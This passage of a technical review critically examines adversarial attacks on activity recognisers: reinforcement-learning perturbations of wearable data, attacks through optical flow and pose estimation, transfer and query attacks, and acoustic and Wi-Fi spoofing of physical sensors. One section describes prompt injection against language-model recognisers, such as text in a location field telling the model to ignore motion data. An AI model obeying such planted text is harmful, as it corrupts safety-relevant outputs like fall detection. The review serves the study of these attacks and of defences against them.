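The controller learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting itself to increase its reward. It receives reward for raising the target's probability, a bonus of 10 for success, and up to 0.5 for placing the perturbation on the gyroscopes and magnetometers. Large changes reduce the reward.

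The idea behind the mask is that gyroscopes and magnetometers are naturally noisy, so changes to their signals should attract less suspicion. Kurniawan doesn't report how noisy each MHealth sensor is, and he didn't test the altered signals against a detector.

The experiment tested attacks on 500 windows. The last column of the table shows the typical change to one reading, in standard deviations. This was calculated from the reported norms, assuming that each attack could alter all 11,500 readings.

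| Attack | Success rate (%) | Average norm of the change | Typical change per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 6.0 | 32.17 | 0.30 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 69.0 | 5.32 | 0.05 |
| Projected gradient descent | 88.6 | 19.74 | 0.18 |
| STAR-RL | 95.2 | 33.66 | 0.31 |

### Did STAR-RL hide its changes?

Kurniawan reports that 51.35% of the perturbation's energy went to the gyroscopes and magnetometers, and treats this as proof that the mask worked. But those sensors supply 12 of the 23 channels, so an attack that spread its energy evenly over the channels would put 52.2% there. The mask therefore had no visible effect on the distribution, which the preprint itself calls "near-proportional" after giving the same 52.2% figure.

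The mask should have had a large effect. Energy grows with the square of the change, so factors of 1.5 and 0.5 turn an even spread into

(12 × 1.5²) / (12 × 1.5² + 11 × 0.5²) = 27 / 29.75 = 91%

For the masked attack to end up at 51%, the unmasked one would have needed to put only about 10% of its energy on the gyroscopes and magnetometers. That is unlikely for projected gradient descent, which moves every reading by the same amount at each step. Perhaps the code applied the mask in only some cases, or later steps undid it. Removing the mask lowered the success rate by only 0.4 points, or two windows out of 500, which also fits a mask that had little effect.

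The reward also gave the controller little incentive to hide its changes. Shifting from evenly spread changes to changes only in the gyroscopes and magnetometers would add about 0.24 to the reward at a step, compared with 10 for success.

### How much better is its success rate?

STAR-RL's 6.6-point lead over projected gradient descent comes to 33 windows, and differences in the set-up, such as the budget, could explain much of it. STAR-RL starts from an ε of 0.8 standard deviations and allows 2.0 for three activities that are hard to disguise. Kurniawan doesn't state the budgets of the other attacks, but the fast gradient sign method changes every reading by exactly ε, so its norm of 32.17 implies an ε of about 0.30. If projected gradient descent had that budget too, STAR-RL was allowed changes more than twice as large. On average, STAR-RL's successful perturbations were 1.7 times the size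 of those from projected gradient descent.

Choosing the target label also raises the success rate. With 12 activities there are 132 pairs of true and false labels, and STAR-RL attacks only the 12 it ranks highest. Without this selection, its success rate fell to 89.8%. Pushing a window towards the false label that the network already scores highest is close to an untargeted attack, so it would not serve someone who needs one particular false label.

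It isn't clear whether the competing attacks used the same favourable targets. When one test removed the choice of methods from STAR-RL, the attack had exactly the same success rate and average number of steps as plain projected gradient descent. If that version kept the favourable targets, plain projected gradient descent probably had them too. If it didn't, the test removed more than the choice of methods, and the 6.6 points cannot be attributed to that choice alone.

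The learned controller may not contribute anything. Kurniawan didn't test a simple rule in its place, such as trying the four methods in a fixed order until one works, so there is no evidence that reinforcement learning was necessary.

All 500 windows come from one volunteer. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten seconds, as in the earlier preprint, although this preprint describes them as non-overlapping. The link to the code is a placeholder, so readers cannot check how the mask or the budgets worked.

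Climbing stairs was the hardest activity to disguise, with a success rate of about 60%, whereas most others exceeded 95%. Yet in the earlier single-sensor experiments, every attempt to imitate climbing stairs succeeded. Both results could arise if the network assigns a wide range of unusual inputs to that class, since altered windows would then be easy to move into the class and hard to move out of it. This is only a possible explanation, because the two experiments trained separate networks.

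STAR-RL also doesn't answer the main question about joint attacks on wearables, which is whether attacking more sensors allows a smaller change to each. A smaller change is the advantage to expect, because altering one sensor group already succeeded 96.46% of the time in the earlier preprint, leaving little room for a higher success rate. Measuring it would require running the same attack on one, two and then all eight sensor groups, and reducing the budget until the attack fails. STAR-RL was tested only on all the sensors at once, with large budgets.

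### What the extra streams cost

The most obvious difficulty in perturbing several streams is gaining access to them. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of breaking into any one of three devices, independently of the others. The attacker then has a 66% chance of getting into at least one and less than a 3% chance of getting into all three. But a single break-in can expose several streams. An attacker who takes over the MHealth ankle device, for example, can alter all three of its streams.

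The attacker must also be able to calculate useful changes for every stream. *Multifaceted Evaluation of Audio-Visual Capability for MLLMs* (2025), a test of language models that accept sound and video, attacked only the video because the models process sound in a way that blocks the gradient. The attacks hardly worked, lowering VideoLLaMA2's accuracy on one action dataset from 73.2% to 72.5% at worst, and the researchers concluded that such models are generally robust. That conclusion was premature. The *SoundBreak* experiments described earlier overturned most of the same model's correct answers by altering the sound, so a stream can be vulnerable even when it is hard to calculate changes for it.

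The attacker may also have trouble synchronising the perturbations. At 50 readings a second, a clock difference of 100 milliseconds between two devices shifts one perturbation by five readings. This matters little in an additive model if each perturbation stays aligned with the signal it alters. But in an early-fusion network, a perturbation designed to combine with a certain value on another channel may coincide with a different one. Zhang, Liang and colleagues found that blanking out sound and video at the same moments harmed recognition more than blanking them out at different moments, when one stream could still compensate for the other. In their transfer attacks, however, timing made a difference of at most 1.5 points, so imperfect synchronisation may not weaken an attack much.

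Altering more streams also creates more chances of detection, but each stream needs a smaller change. Suppose the single-stream attack, with its ε of 0.30, has a 20% chance of setting off an alarm, and the joint attack halves the change in each stream. If halving the change also halves the chance of an alarm, each stream has a 10% chance and the joint attack is caught 27% of the time, more often than the single-stream attack. If the chance falls with the square of the change, each stream has a 5% chance and the joint attack is caught only 14% of the time, less often than the single-stream attack.

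Alarms that compare streams with each other pose a different problem. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* notes that changes to body-worn sensors must stay within each sensor's limits and preserve the correlations produced by rigid-body movement. For example, an accelerometer and a gyroscope in the same ankle device cannot plausibly show a still leg and a swinging one. An attacker who controls only the accelerometer may be unable to avoid such a contradiction. One who controls both can keep the readings consistent, but only by giving up many of the changes that would fool the classifier most efficiently. The attack by Zhang, Liang and colleagues instead pushes the streams' features apart, so a check for agreement between sound and picture might catch it more easily than an ordinary joint attack.

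## What happens when streams share a source or are read by one language model?

An attacker normally has to break into several devices to attack several streams, but some recognisers compute two or three of their streams from the same sensor. For example, a camera can supply colour frames, optical flow and a skeleton (the estimated positions of the person's joints). The fusion step may treat these as three separate inputs, even though an attacker who alters the pixels can corrupt all three.

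A shared source weakens any defence that relies on outvoting a bad stream. Suppose, as before, that an attacker has a 30% chance of breaking into any one device. If three streams come from three devices, he has a 22% chance of breaking into at least two and winning a majority vote. If all three come from one camera, his chance is 30%, the same as if the system had only one stream. Wearables have derived streams too. Phones, for example, can report gravity, linear acceleration and orientation separately but compute them from the same few motion sensors.

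Streams from separate sensors can also share a component later in processing, as in some newer recognisers that describe the sensor readings in words and pass the descriptions to one language model. Text planted in one description can then change how the model processes the others. Whether the streams share a source or a language model, the attack spreads through the shared component, and limiting each stream's weight in the fusion step doesn't stop it.

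### How one change to the pixels reaches two streams

A two-stream video recogniser has one network that classifies colour frames and another that classifies optical flow, and it combines their scores. The flow field Xₙ = F(iₙ, iₙ₊₁) estimates how far each point moves between frame n and the next frame. When an attacker changes frame n, the error spreads in four steps:

1. The colour network reads the altered frame directly.
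2. The flow algorithm compares the altered frame with the frames before and after it, so two flow fields are wrong.
3. The motion network reads a stack of flow fields that includes these two.
4. The fusion step combines two scores that both depend on the altered pixels.

The gradient of the fused margin m has one term for each route:

dm/diₙ = ∂m/∂iₙ + (∂m/∂Xₙ₋₁)(∂Xₙ₋₁/∂iₙ) + (∂m/∂Xₙ)(∂Xₙ/∂iₙ)

The first term is the effect through the colour network, and the other two are the effects through the flow. An attacker who follows this gradient carries out a joint attack while changing only one set of pixels.

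Small changes in brightness can greatly alter the estimated flow. Many flow methods assume that a point keeps its brightness as it moves. In one dimension, the estimated movement is then u = −Iₜ / Iₓ, where Iₜ is the change in brightness at a fixed position and Iₓ is the slope of the brightness across the picture. On a faint slope of 2 levels per pixel, a movement of one pixel lowers the brightness at a fixed position by 2 levels. An attacker who adds 2 levels to the second frame reduces the estimate to zero. On a slope of 20 levels per pixel, the same change alters the estimate by only a tenth of a pixel. Real algorithms combine evidence from many points, so the attacker has to change a whole region.

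Sharing pixels also constrains the attacker, because the change that best fools the colour network may not be the one that best distorts the flow. Suppose the fused margin is 9, and a pixel change of size ε can lower it by up to 20ε through the colour network and 30ε through the flow. If the attacker could change the two inputs separately, he would need an ε of 9/50, or 0.18. If both inputs come from the same pixels and the best change for one is unrelated to the best change for the other, the most he can lower the margin is roughly √(20² + 30²)ε = 36ε, so he needs an ε of 0.25. That is still less than the 0.30 he would need through the flow alone.

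### Changing the flow directly

In the EPIC-Kitchens experiments, Yang, Lin and colleagues changed the frames and the flow separately. An attacker could do that only with access to the system after it had computed the flow. Such an attacker could also create flow fields that no camera input would produce, because neighbouring fields computed from video share a frame and can't vary independently.

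For flow networks that learn from data, this second limit may be weak. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (Schrodi, Saikia and Brox, 2021) shows that an attacker with full knowledge of the network and access to both frames could make it output almost any chosen flow, including a field in the shape of the number 42. The perturbation budget was 0.02, or about 5 of 255 brightness levels if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The evidence is a set of example pictures rather than a success rate, and each example uses a single pair of frames. To control a whole stack, an attacker would have to make each inner frame produce two chosen fields at once.

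The same networks largely withstood small universal perturbations, which use one pattern for every video. Schrodi and colleagues conclude that flow networks are robust as long as attackers can't access the image stream, but their patch tests show that this robustness depends on the network. They pasted a striped black-and-white disc over about 2% of each driving scene. At the median position, the disc raised the average error of an older network, FlowNetC, from 11.5 to 23.4 pixels but did not harm a newer one, RAFT.

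### Attacks on flow-based recognisers

In *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018) altered a video's pixels so that the optical flow computed from them would lead a recogniser to the wrong label. The recogniser computed ten flow fields from 11 frames of a UCF-101 clip and chose among 101 actions. Conventional flow algorithms don't easily provide the gradients the attack needed, so they used FlowNet2, a neural network that estimates flow.

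With a budget of 0.005, a single step that changed all 11 frames cut accuracy from 74.0% to 25.7%. A slower version changed one frame at a time, starting with the frame that had the largest average gradient, and recalculated the gradient after each change. It cut accuracy to 3.8%, and its successful attacks changed an average of 2.9 frames. With a budget of 0.015, it cut accuracy to 0.8%, slightly below chance. Across all budgets, more than 40% of its successful attacks changed only one frame, which can affect at most two of the ten flow fields.

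The perturbations were much less effective against recognisers that used conventional flow algorithms. At the smallest perturbation budget, the one-step attack lowered accuracy by 4.3 points with TV-L1 and by 0.7 points with Farnebäck. At seven times that budget, accuracy fell below 30% with both. Using a flow algorithm without gradients therefore means the attacker needs larger perturbations, but it doesn't prevent the attack.

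Inkawhich and colleagues argue that fooling the motion stream compromises the whole recogniser, because motion is usually the more accurate stream. They didn't test a fused recogniser, so this remains an assumption. *Motion-Excited Sampler* (2020) provides some support from the opposite direction, with an attack on the colour stream. When the researchers recomputed the flow from the altered video, the accuracy of a separate flow recogniser fell from 40.6% to 12.4% on Something-Something V2, a dataset in which motion is especially important. The comparison is with clean video, so noise in general could have caused some of the drop.

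An attack on one stream can also carry over only weakly to another. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020) reports a different kind of attack, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that a small pattern later triggers a chosen label. The researchers put the pattern in the colour frames and computed the flow from those frames. The attack succeeded 68.5% of the time on the colour network and 15.2% on the flow network. When the recogniser averaged the two networks' scores, the attack still succeeded 54.7% of the time, because the flow network's correct scores often failed to outweigh the colour network's wrong ones.

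*FeatureFool* (2025) used motion to choose the perturbation. Patterns taken from the frames with the most optical flow fooled the I3D video network 72% of the time on each of two datasets, compared with 56% and 59% for patterns from random frames. Motion evidently helps an attacker find effective patterns, but the experiment doesn't measure the damage to a separate flow stream.

### Skeletons estimated from video

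Many recognisers classify a moving skeleton instead of the video itself. An attacker can alter the joint positions directly, for example by intercepting them on their way to a cloud server, where *Bones of Contention* (2025) says recognition typically takes place. Direct changes can produce impossible bodies, so *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (Liu, Akhtar and Mian, 2019) adds constraints that keep the skeleton anatomically plausible and its movement smooth. *Bones of Contention* similarly constrains bone lengths and movement over time.

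An attacker who alters the pixels leaves the construction of the skeleton to the pose estimator, the network that locates the joints. Mroczek and Kepski (2026), in *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition*, tested how far the resulting errors affect the recognised action. Their attack doesn't use gradients. For each frame, it tries up to about 900 altered versions and keeps the changes that move the estimated joints furthest from their original positions. The measure is object keypoint similarity, which averages the following score over the visible joints:

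exp(−d² / (2s²κ²))

Here d is the distance a joint has moved, s is the size of the person, and κ is a tolerance for that type of joint. The score is 1 for a joint that hasn't moved and 0.61 for one that has moved by sκ.

The researchers attacked four pose estimators on part of the test set of Penn Action, a collection of sports videos, and passed the resulting skeletons to the recogniser PoseC3D. The table gives PoseC3D's accuracy in percent. The random noise had the same budget as the attack.

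| Pose estimator | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0 | 78.1 | 72.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 73.5 | 72.4 | 66.3 |
| YOLO-Pose M | 76.8 | 72.5 | 69.9 |
| YOLO-Pose S | 71.7 | 65.3 | 57.9 |

The attack lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points, but noise explains much of the drop for the two YOLO-Pose models. For YOLO-Pose M, noise alone accounted for 4.3 of the 6.9 points. These effects are small compared with those of the white-box attacks on flow, partly because the attacker aimed only to disturb the skeleton and did so without using the recogniser. The recogniser had also not been trained on Penn Action, so its robustness might differ on data like its training data.

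The attack often made the system fail to detect the person. The first two estimators rely on a separate network to find the person before they locate the joints. With ResNet-50, the average number of missed detections per video rose from 4.9 to 16.3. Supplying the person's location from the clean frames reduced the damage to the skeleton by 59%. The person detector is therefore another shared component, and any other stream that relies on it could fail at the same time.

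### Colour video and skeletons fused

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness in RGB-Skeleton Action Recognition*, attacked a recogniser that fuses colour video with skeleton data, using a separate network to extract features from each. They used NTU RGB+D, which has 56,880 clips of 60 activities, and iMiGUE, which has 18,419 clips of small gestures. The attack was 20-step projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255 for each attacked stream.

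They also tested a defence called the attention-based modality reweighter, which multiplies each stream's features by learned weights. They combined it with adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked examples. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and training | No attack | Video attacked | Skeleton attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU, ordinary | 88.1 | 2.1 | 11.8 | 0.2 |
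| NTU, adversarial | 61.4 | 61.4 | 40.4 | 40.3 |
| NTU, with reweighter | 81.7 | 68.5 | 80.4 | 66.5 |
| iMiGUE, ordinary | 62.4 | 0.1 | 7.0 | 0.1 |
| iMiGUE, adversarial | 39.0 | 39.0 | 31.9 | 32.0 |
| iMiGUE, with reweighter | 43.9 | 43.9 | 32.9 | 32.9 |

Without a defence, corrupting one stream was again enough to make the fused recogniser fail. On NTU, it was right for only 2.1% of clips when the attacker changed the video, while a recogniser that used only the clean skeleton would have been right for 81.5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that skeletons are more robust than video, but the evidence is weak because the attack budgets for the two streams are not comparable, even though they are numerically equal.

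The experiment also assumes that the attacker can change either stream without affecting the other. That is realistic if a separate sensor records the skeleton. If the system estimates the skeleton from the same video, the "video attacked" column overstates the system's robustness, because changing the video would also change the skeleton. The last column probably understates it in that case, because the attacker couldn't choose the two changes independently.

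The defence's advertised improvement of 43.77% is the difference between two composite scores, not a gain in accuracy. Each score adds accuracy on clean data to average accuracy under attack. On NTU, when both streams are attacked, the gain over plain adversarial training is 26 points, which is still large.

The reweighting may not be the cause. The weights are fixed after training, so they can't reduce the influence of whichever stream is under attack in a given clip. On NTU, their averages are nearly the same for video (0.31) and skeleton (0.32 to 0.33). The reweighter's training also included clean examples, which the formula for plain adversarial training leaves out.

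On iMiGUE, the defended recogniser scored 43.89% whether or not the attacker changed the video. It had probably stopped using the video, since a recogniser with only the skeleton scored 46.86%. In a system that estimates skeletons from video, a recogniser that ignored the colour stream would still be exposed to the altered pixels through the skeleton.

### When a language model reads every stream

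A language model can recognise activities from a written summary of the sensor readings. A translator g turns the readings x into a description d = g(x), such as a few sentences about the strength and rhythm of a movement. The system joins this to an instruction s and to context c, such as the person's location, and the model f returns the activity:

y = f(s ⊕ d ⊕ c)

The symbol ⊕ means joining the texts end to end. The model receives a single sequence of words, and nothing in this design reliably separates instructions from data. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text that the model treats as an instruction. An attacker could, for instance, use the location field to tell the model to ignore the motion description. The motion readings and their description would still be accurate, but they would no longer determine the answer.

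The attack also works differently from a numerical perturbation. Some fusion rules cap each stream's influence, but a language model's attention layers mix all the fields, so no field has a fixed share of the decision. A short planted sentence can therefore change the task itself, and the attacker needs neither gradients nor a perturbation budget in sensor units.

In *AegisAgent*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied such attacks on recognisers that use accelerometers and gyroscopes. In their threat model, the attacker can alter the readings before the system describes them, for instance with noise or slow drift (the signal path), rewrite the description (the text path), or change the complete text that the model receives (the prompt path). They assume that the attacker knows the model fully, although many of their 15 attacks only require rewording.

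The three paths differ in how much they reveal about prompt injection. Altering the signal is ordinary sensor tampering, and an attacker who can rewrite the whole description could describe a fall as a walk without injecting a prompt. Some attacks in the collection only swap in synonyms. Prompt injection matters most when the attacker controls one minor field and the sensor description stays intact, but the preprint doesn't report results for that case separately.

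In a first experiment, Wang and colleagues attacked IMUGPT-2.0, which generates artificial motion data from text to train a recogniser. Accuracy on three public datasets fell from 92.1% to 52.7%, from 88.5% to 47.9% and from 85.3% to 45.3%. These results show that corrupted text can spoil training data, but they don't measure an attack on a recogniser already in use.

The main experiment paired each of five recognition systems with each of four language models, which assigned the final labels. An attack counted as successful if it turned a correct prediction into any wrong one. Without a defence, success rates ranged from 59.0% to 63.5%. For each language model, the rate was identical to one decimal place across all five systems. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the researchers may have measured the rate once per language model and reused it.

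They also rated how dangerous the wrong labels were, from 1 to 5. Attacks on the text averaged 2.7, attacks on the complete prompt 3.0, attacks on the signal 3.55 and "hybrid" attacks 3.97. Errors caused by planted instructions were thus rated less dangerous than those caused by tampering with the readings, although the scores measure how severe the errors were, not how often they occurred.

### What AegisAgent adds

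AegisAgent, the defence the preprint is named after, has three stages. It first cleans the readings and removes suspicious words. It then checks whether the text agrees with the signal's features and with the context. If they disagree, it has a language model reason through the case several times, takes the median score and starts again if any attempt produces an objection.

Averaged over the 20 combinations, the defence detected 85% of attacks and lowered their success rate from 61% to 32%, so attacks still changed nearly a third of the originally correct predictions. In the comparison with rival defences, the preprint reports 93.0% detection and a 27.2% success rate as AegisAgent's averages, but these are exactly the figures for its best single combination. With one rival defence, 74.3% of attacks succeeded, a higher rate than for any undefended system in the main experiment, so the two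 sets of results probably don't share a baseline.

The preprint doesn't report how often AegisAgent raises a false alarm on clean input. It also doesn't test an adaptive attack. That omission matters because the defence uses a language model to read the suspicious text, so text written to mislead both that model and the recogniser might pass the check.

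## Can these attacks work without the model's parameters or on physical sensors?

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker had the model's parameters and could change the sensor data directly. An attacker without the parameters can often make a wearable recogniser return a wrong label, but rarely the specific one he wants. If he can't change the data directly, he can still disturb some sensors from outside, and several groups of researchers have done this live to motion chips and Wi-Fi links. None of those live attacks disturbed two different kinds of sensor in one fused recogniser.

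### Three ways to do without the parameters

A transfer attack uses a substitute. The attacker trains or downloads a model for the same task, computes a perturbation on it, and applies that perturbation to the target. The linear example from the start of the report shows when this works. If the attacker moves each of n readings by ε in the direction that suits the substitute, and that direction also suits the target for a share q of the readings, the target's score changes by about

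ε · m · n · (2q − 1)

where m is again the average size of the target's weights. With q = 1 the attack loses nothing, with q = 0.75 it has half its effect, and with q = 0.5 it has none. A targeted attack is harder to transfer because the two models have to agree about one particular wrong class.

A query attack works on the target itself. The attacker submits altered windows, sees how the output p changes, and estimates the gradient one reading at a time:

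∂p/∂xᵢ ≈ (p(x + h·eᵢ) − p(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ picks out reading i and h is a small change in its value. An MHealth window has 11,500 readings, so one gradient takes 23,000 queries. At one window a second, each step of the attack takes more than six hours. The method also needs probabilities, whereas a finished product may show only the label. Attackers can use fewer queries by searching over a few properties of a disturbance, such as its strength and rhythm, since ten properties take 20 queries per step. They can also use the target's outputs to label data for a substitute model, an approach that Sah and Ghasemzadeh describe but don't test.

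A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that works on many windows. For a target class t, the attacker tries to

minimise the average over windows x of L(f(x + δ), t), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker computes one pattern in advance, so he doesn't need to read the victim's data during the attack. This usually requires a larger change to the data, because the same pattern has to work on windows that differ from each other. He can compute the pattern on a substitute model, which combines this method with transfer.

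### Transfer between wearable models

Sah and Ghasemzadeh ran the main study of transfer on wearables. They altered recorded data in software, and each model used a single accelerometer. In the first experiment, they trained six kinds of classifier on 45 statistics computed from each 2.56-second window. They computed perturbations on one of these, a small neural network, and tested them on the other five. The table gives success rates in percent on MHealth, with the budget mentioned earlier for the many-step attack, a quarter of the range.

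| Classifier attacked | Many steps, any wrong label | Carlini-Wagner, any wrong label | Many steps, "sitting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neural network itself | 97.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| Logistic regression | 81.2 | 14.2 | 72.3 |
| Support vector machine | 80.5 | 7.3 | 31.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 79.7 | 3.7 | 26.5 |
| Decision tree | 84.6 | 38.9 | 18.9 |
| Random forest | 85.6 | 12.0 | 5.2 |

The most precise attack, Carlini-Wagner, transfers worst because its perturbation stops just past the neural network's decision boundary, and another classifier's boundary is usually somewhere else. The 7.3% for the support vector machine is below the 9.5% of clean test windows that this classifier gets wrong.

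The high rates in the first column are probably due partly to the size of the perturbation budget. A one-step perturbation computed on the neural network fooled the decision tree in 89.5% of cases, but the neural network itself in only 87.1%. A perturbation that harms an unrelated classifier more than the one it was designed for may simply be corrupting the data in the window. The experiment had no control with random noise of the same size to test this. The "sitting" column is more convincing, because noise is unlikely to produce one chosen label in 72% of cases.

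On a third dataset, which seven people recorded during daily routines, the many-step attack made each of the other five classifiers predict "sitting" in at most 6.1% of cases. Sah and Ghasemzadeh suspect that different classifiers learn different patterns from everyday data because it is noisier. If so, transfer results from cleaner exercise recordings overstate the danger to a device in normal use.

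Decision trees and nearest neighbours have been recommended as more robust classifiers, but that advice holds only against targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong label. The same perturbations still made both classifiers choose some wrong label in about 80% to 85% of cases on MHealth. Perturbations computed on a nearest-neighbour model trained on another dataset fooled each of the six classifiers 77% to 90% of the time.

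### Other people, other positions, other datasets

An attacker may have the right kind of model but not the victim's data. To simulate this, Sah and Ghasemzadeh trained one convolutional network on half of the people in a dataset and another on the rest, then tested perturbations made for the first network on the second. Untargeted attacks, which try to cause any error, transferred well on MHealth and on UCI, a dataset recorded with waist-worn phones. Targeted attacks, which try to make the model predict a specific wrong activity, mostly failed.

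The results across body positions are less consistent. In the best cases, perturbations computed for a wrist model made a chest model output a wrong label more than 90% of the time (untargeted) and the attacker's chosen label 80% of the time (targeted). From ankle to wrist, the best untargeted rate was 98%, but the targeted rate was zero. From chest to ankle, untargeted rates ranged from 0% to 40%, and targeted rates were close to zero.

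Sah and Ghasemzadeh attribute this pattern to distance, since the wrist is nearer to the chest than the ankle is. Three pairs, each tested in one direction, are too few to establish that. They also suggest that transfer depends on how many features two models share, which they measure by the target model's accuracy on the source model's clean data. But that accuracy was 24% for the wrist-to-chest pair and 19% to 20% for the other two, a small difference compared with targeted success rates of 80% and zero.

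It is also unclear which windows the target models received. The ankle model labels only 19% of clean chest windows correctly, so 81% of chest windows would count as successful attacks without being altered. The reported success rates of 0% to 40% are far lower, so the researchers must have altered ankle windows instead or counted only some of the chest windows.

Targeted attacks almost never transfer between datasets. Perturbations computed on a UCI model never produced the chosen label on an MHealth model. They caused some error in at most 40.2% of cases, which required a perturbation budget of 45% of the range. With a budget of 5%, they caused errors in less than 0.2% of cases.

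Many-step perturbations computed on the daily-life model made the UCI model output "sitting" in up to 11.7% of cases. This may not be transfer, because the UCI model may simply label some unfamiliar windows as sitting. One-step perturbations produced "sitting" on the UCI model almost as often, in 11.5% of cases, although they succeeded in only 0.4% of cases on the daily-life model. As the budget grew, the many-step attack's success rate rose from 52% to 97% on the daily-life model but fell to 4.2% on the UCI model.

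Sah and Ghasemzadeh conclude that designers should train on private data. That would hinder an attacker who has to rely on a public dataset, but not one who can query the product and train a substitute model on its outputs. All these models used one sensor each, so the experiments don't show how well an attack transfers between two recognisers that each fuse several sensors. The December 2025 preprint found that, within one fused network, perturbations made for one kind of sensor almost never worked on another kind.

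### Universal attacks on radar and Wi-Fi

Millimetre-wave radar recognises activities from short radio waves that bounce off the body. In *Universal Targeted Adversarial Attacks Against mmWave-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) attacked the two common designs: voxel-based recognisers, which sort the reflections into a grid of small cubes, and heatmap-based recognisers, which read an image of the reflections' strength. The attacks change the radar data in software, and radar is the only kind of sensor involved.

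The universal targeted attack has a reported average success rate of over 90%. This average can't be treated as a black-box result, because Xie and colleagues study attackers with and without knowledge of the model, and a single average doesn't show how much less often attacks succeed without that knowledge. It does suggest that a fixed pattern can force a chosen label on radar data, which is useful to an attacker who can't compute a new perturbation for every window.

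Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evasion Attacks and Countermeasures in Deep Learning-Based Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition*, give a clearer figure for an attacker who can overhear the Wi-Fi sensing signals but knows nothing about the victim's system. The attacker sorts the signals into clusters, treats each cluster as a gesture, and trains a substitute model on these invented labels. Perturbations from the substitute succeeded 80% of the time on average. A universal perturbation succeeded up to 95.6% of the time across rooms and models. Both attacks apparently altered signal samples in software. The overheard signals also came from the same setting as the victim's, which removes the main obstacle in the comparison between wearable datasets.

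### Changing the data or disturbing the sensor

An attacker who controls a device, an app or the link to a server can set sensor readings to exact values. They have to break in first, and operators can make that harder with encryption and signed data.

Signatures don't help when the attacker disturbs the sensor itself, because the device then signs a reading that is already false. He doesn't have to break into anything either. But he has to be close enough for his signal to arrive, and he loses precision. The recogniser receives

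x′ = x + T(δ)

where δ is what he sends out and T is everything that happens to it on the way, including distance, reflections and the sensor's own electronics. T changes when the victim turns round or someone opens a door. An attacker can prepare for this by averaging the loss over many versions of T as well as many windows, which again tends to require a larger change. Some sensors also limit which changes are possible at all. An attacker who can shake a motion chip may have no means of making it report less movement.

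### Sound and motion chips

A common type of accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs. When the device accelerates, the mass shifts, and the chip measures the shift as acceleration. Sound also pushes on the mass, usually with little effect, but near the resonant frequency of the mass and its springs, the small pushes build up. Tom's Hardware's *'Walnut' Attack Uses Sound To Trick Sensors* quotes the researchers' explanation that such sound can displace the mass in a way the chip can't distinguish from real movement.

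The false vibration is much faster than any human movement, so a recogniser might be expected to ignore it. Sampling can defeat that expectation. If a circuit takes s readings a second without first removing fast vibrations, a vibration of frequency f appears in the data at

|f − k · s|

where k is the whole number that makes the result smallest. To take invented numbers, at 50 readings a second a vibration of 1,001 Hz would look like one of 1 Hz, about the rhythm of a slow walk.

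In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could use sound to control an accelerometer's output instead of just disabling it. In their abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Acoustic Attack Against Accelerometers* (2017), they trace the weakness to flaws in the circuits around the sensor's mass. According to Electronics360's *MEMS Accelerometers May Be Vulnerable To Sound Wave Attacks* (2017), tones in a video made a phone's accelerometer produce a signal that spelled "WALNUT", and a similar method added false steps to a Fitbit. The researchers also disrupted the steering of a toy car controlled by a phone's accelerometer.

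These demonstrations attacked one accelerometer at a time, and none involved a trained activity recogniser. A phone lying still is also an easy case because its true signal is almost constant. When a person is walking with the sensor, the false signal combines with movement that the attacker doesn't know in advance. The experiments make it plausible that sound could create a false burst of activity, but they are much weaker evidence that it could make a fall look like sitting, which would require cancelling a large real signal.

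Security blogger Bruce Schneier didn't think the attack mattered much for fitness trackers, but he expected it to become critical once devices act on their own readings. A monitor that calls for help after a fall is one such device.

### Radio interference and Wi-Fi channel measurements

A Wi-Fi receiver measures the channel, meaning how the path from the sender weakens and delays the signal. Part of every packet is known in advance, so if the sender transmits x and the receiver picks up y = Hx, it can calculate the channel H as y / x. A moving person changes the reflections and therefore H, and the recogniser classifies those changes. If another device adds a signal z, the receiver instead calculates

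Ĥ = (Hx + z) / x = H + z/x

and the recogniser treats the extra term as movement in the room.

In *IS-WARS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues attacked activity recognition live on a single Wi-Fi link, using interference from a device that used another radio standard in the same band. The attacker doesn't use the network's parameters. He adjusts his own transmission, watches how the channel measurements respond, and tries to distort them without disrupting the traffic. Ten volunteers performed five activities for 25,000 seconds in total. The researchers trained a network on 80% of the recordings and tested it on 10% that were clean and 10% made under attack.

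| Interference | Packets received (%) | Recognition accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 93 |
| One harmless device | 49.1 | 76 |
| The attacker | 84.1 | 53 |
| Both | 47.4 | 59 |

Guessing among five equally common labels would be right 20% of the time, so the 53% that Huang and colleagues call close to random guessing is well above chance. The harmless device alone lowered accuracy by 17 points, so almost any interference would cause part of the attacker's 40-point drop. The attack does more damage than the harmless device while still letting nearly all the traffic through. An operator who watches only for lost packets would therefore miss the attack, even though they would notice the harmless device.

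The link limits how strong the disturbance can be, much as ε does in a simulated attack. Above a certain level, the sender waits for a quieter moment or the receiver discards the damaged packets, so the remaining measurements are less distorted. The attack was untargeted, and among the gentle activities it affected resting most, with 61% of samples mislabelled. Interference resembles motion, so it can hide stillness more easily than imitate it. Rest was also hard to fake in the single-sensor attacks on MHealth.

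Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WiAdv*, went further and chose the false label. Their target was Widar3.0, a recogniser of six hand gestures, and their attacker didn't know how it processes signals or classifies them. The attack relies on the Doppler effect. If a reflected path changes in length at speed v, the phase θ of a signal with frequency f turns at the rate

dθ/dt = 2πf · v/c

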